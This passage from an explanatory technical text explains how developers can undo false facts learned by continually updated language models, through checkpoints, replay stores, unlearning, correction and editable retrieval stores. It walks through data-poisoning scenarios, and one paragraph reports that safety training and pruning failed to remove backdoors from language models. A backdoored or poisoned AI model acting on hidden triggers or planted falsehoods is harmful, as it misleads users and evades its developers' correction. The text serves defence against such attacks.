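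A developer can avoid retraining by giving each fact or source its own adapter. Metales and Grabenheinrich cite a system called MEGa that stores each memory this way. If all the adapters were trained separately on the same frozen model, deleting one leaves the others unchanged. The deletion also removes any true knowledge in that adapter, such as other stories from the same website. However, the system must choose the right adapters for every question, and it may struggle with questions that need facts from several of them.

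### Undoing one document

Suppose a model updates its weights every night. On 6 May it trains on the post that names Frist as mayor, and on 16 May a resident complains about the model's wrong answer. The developer's options depend on the records.

| What the developer has kept | Possible repair | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current weights | Train on a correction | Some effects of the lie may remain |
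| A checkpoint from every night | Return to the last one that names the right mayor | The lie may already be partly learned |
| Checkpoints and each night's documents | Return to 5 May and retrain without the post | Copies or summaries of the post may teach the lie again |
| Checkpoints, documents and a record of what the system made from each document | Retrain without the post and everything made from it | Other people's independent copies may remain |

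A checkpoint that still answers correctly may already have been trained on the lie, because a model may need several training steps before its answer changes. If the model trains on copies of the post for three nights and first names Frist after the third, the last checkpoint with the right answer has already had two nights of training on the lie. To find a checkpoint from before the lie, the developer needs to know when the first copy arrived.

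The list of documents may not be enough either, because replay can train the model on the post again. Metales and Grabenheinrich's system replays claims from a store of the 512 most surprising claims it has accepted, so a lie about a known fact is likely to stay there and enter training repeatedly. The developer has to remove the lie from the replay store as well as from the documents of 6 May, along with any paraphrases of it that the system wrote for training and any conversations in which the model had already called Frist the mayor.

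A record of sources also helps with lies nobody has noticed yet. If the account that posted about Frist turns out to be fake, the developer can find everything else the model learned from it. Without the record, the developer can remove each of those claims only after someone notices an error it caused.

### Unlearning and correction

Without a usable checkpoint, the developer has to change the current weights. Unlearning is the general name for methods that try to make a model forget chosen material without training it again from the start. A simple version reverses the usual gradient step, so that it raises the loss on the unwanted text:

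$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}(\theta)$$

Unlearning trains the model to avoid an answer without giving it a replacement. The table shows a calculation with only three possible names, where each step changes their scores directly with a learning rate of 1. Unlearning trains against "Frist", while correction trains on "Okoro" in the ordinary way.

| Name | After learning the lie | After ten unlearning steps | After ten correction steps |
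|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Frist | 90% | 3% | 5% |
| Joan Pell | 7% | 93% | 3% |
| Martin Okoro | 3% | 4% | 92% |

Unlearning makes the model name the old mayor again. Each step raises the probabilities of the other names in proportion to their current values, so the most likely of them gains most. More careful methods also train on text that the model should keep, which limits the damage to other knowledge. But if that text has to include the correct mayor's name, the method is partly a correction.

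A developer also can't confirm that unlearning has worked just by asking the model about the mayor. As with O'Neill's forgotten facts, traces of the lie may remain, and the model might name Frist again if it is asked a different question or trained further.

Correcting a lie takes little effort, and the developer doesn't need to know where the lie came from. In Tian and Rizoiu's card game, however, correction restored the model's answers but not its decisions when false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training.

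The damage went beyond the false fact. Some questions in the game had the same answer whether the capital was the true one or the false one. The corrected model answered only 39.1% of these correctly, compared with 86.1% for a model that had received the same correction but had never learned the lie. The correction itself seems to have contributed. It lowered the poisoned models' accuracy in the game by between 27 and 72 percentage points compared with the same amount of training on unrelated text, after allowing for the correction's effect on clean models.

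Correction did much less harm when the false statements had only been added alongside the true ones. But it also damaged the decisions of Llama and Gemma models that had never learned a lie, so some of the harm may come from training on a narrow set of sentences. Such training can also reduce general knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B lost about four points on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, after training that included true statements about capitals, and nearly eight after similar training about the spleen. A developer could mix in older text to reduce the loss, but should test both decisions and answers afterwards.

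Methods that don't target a particular fact are less reliable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on models with backdoors, and none removed the backdoors. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, which cut harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their MMLU score. When the researchers deleted 90% of the network, backdoors that made answers negative became stronger, even though MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. *Position* (2025), which reviews the dangers of model editing, describes a way to recover a model's original answers after malicious edits, but it works only for edits made through the prompt, which don't change the weights.

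### Keeping changeable facts outside the weights

A developer can avoid most of these repairs by storing the mayor's name in a document collection that the model searches. But an ordinary collection keeps the old articles about Pell when it adds the report about Okoro, and a search may return one of the old articles. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ERASE, a system that edits the collection whenever a document arrives. It would handle the newspaper report as follows.

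1. It finds the stored facts that are most similar to the report, such as "Joan Pell is mayor of Dunmarsh".
2. A language model judges whether the report supports each fact, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. If the report contradicts a fact, the system marks the fact as false from that date or rewrites it to name Okoro.
3. It extracts any other new facts from the report and adds them with the date.

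The researchers tested ERASE on news about facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024 and on invented conversations. When the text stated each change directly, ERASE was 6 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval, depending on the model and the test. Adding it to a more advanced retrieval system raised accuracy from 36.8% to 47.9%.

ERASE did no better than the alternatives when a change had consequences that the text didn't mention. For example, if Bob says he has changed jobs, the system should infer that Jane is no longer his colleague. In Dunmarsh, it might replace Pell as mayor but still list her as head of a committee that the mayor always chairs.

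ERASE also assumes that new documents are true. Paid workers confirmed that each news article in the test supported the fact it was meant to report, so the test contained no lies. If the false post about Frist arrived after the newspaper report, that post alone could lead the system to mark Okoro's correct entry as false or rewrite it to name Frist. An ordinary collection would at least keep both the report and the post.

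The damage is easier to undo than a change to the weights, but only if the developer has kept enough information. ERASE records when each fact became true or false, but not which document caused the change. When ERASE rewrites a fact, it replaces the old entry and starts a new history. A developer who also recorded the source of each change and kept the old wording could delete everything that came from the post and restore Okoro's entry, without any training or any effect on other facts.

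### Whether training resists false text better

Garg (2025), in *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity*, argues that when a collection contains fake documents, training a model on it is safer than having the model search it. A search may return a fake document and lead the model to a wrong answer. Garg writes that training on the whole collection would tend not to change the model's weights in response to false information unless it is very common. His example is a campaign in which attackers flood the web with fake security advisories.

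Garg develops AI systems for a security company, and he states at the start of the paper that his analysis is subjective and based on that experience. He doesn't report an experiment that gives a trained model and a retrieval system the same mixture of true and false documents. He acknowledges that training alone may not be enough to resist fakes.

The argument has some merit when fakes are rare. If one of a hundred advisories gives the wrong fix, a model that learns how often each fix appears should give the wrong one a probability of about 1%. A search that returns only the fake could make the same model give the wrong fix almost every time. Retrieving twenty advisories instead of one would remove much of this difference.

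The argument is weakest in Garg's own example. Attackers can flood the web with false claims that outnumber the honest advisories, especially when a security flaw is new, and Krestnikov's models preferred a consistent falsehood once it was in the majority. Training also has no rule for ignoring rare claims. A retrieval system can restrict its search to publishers that the developer trusts, and drop any publisher as soon as it proves unreliable.

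Someone still has to decide which publishers deserve that trust when using retrieval, so neither design protects against a forged council website. The choice between them depends more on how often the information changes and how quickly somebody might need to remove it.

| Information | Better place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office holders, prices, opening hours | Retrieval store | It changes often, and an error needs a quick repair |
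| One user's personal details | That user's own store | It shouldn't affect answers to anyone else |
| News from a single source | Retrieval store, with the source named | Later reports may contradict it |
| Vocabulary, languages and ways of working | Weights | It changes slowly and is hard to look up one fact at a time |
| Settled knowledge that many sources share | Weights | The model can draw on it in reasoning without a search |

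### Immediate updates and reviewed batches

A developer can use both designs, updating the retrieval store quickly and the weights slowly. The newspaper report about Okoro can enter the store within minutes, but the model trains on it only after people have reviewed the batch it belongs to. If the newspaper misread the count and prints a correction two days later, the reviewers see both articles before the model trains on either. A system that updates its weights immediately would already have learned the mistake and would need the correction to undo it.

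The delay before training helps as well as the review, because it gives people time to expose lies. Suppose people expose half of the remaining lies every three days. About 20% would still be undetected seven days after publication. In a weekly batch, however, a claim that arrives the night before training gets almost no delay. Making each claim wait seven days would be safer, but true news would also reach the weights a week late. An attacker who knows the schedule can still choose lies that nobody is likely to check.

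Garg recommends fine-tuning monthly or quarterly and testing the result on a public benchmark. The benchmark can catch forgetting, but it is a poor way to detect lies the model has learned. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capitals, the model that had learned false capitals scored only 0.31 points lower on MMLU than the one that had learned true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers therefore have to check the claims directly, starting with those that contradict the current model or come from only one source.

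Garg also prefers several specialised models to one general model, partly because they are easier to audit. This would limit the reach of a mistaken approval, since a lie in the model that answers questions about local government wouldn't affect the one that checks software. But an approved lie would still reach every user of that model until the next batch. The developer can shorten that time by immediately putting the correct name in the retrieval store, which adds it to the prompt when someone asks about the mayor.
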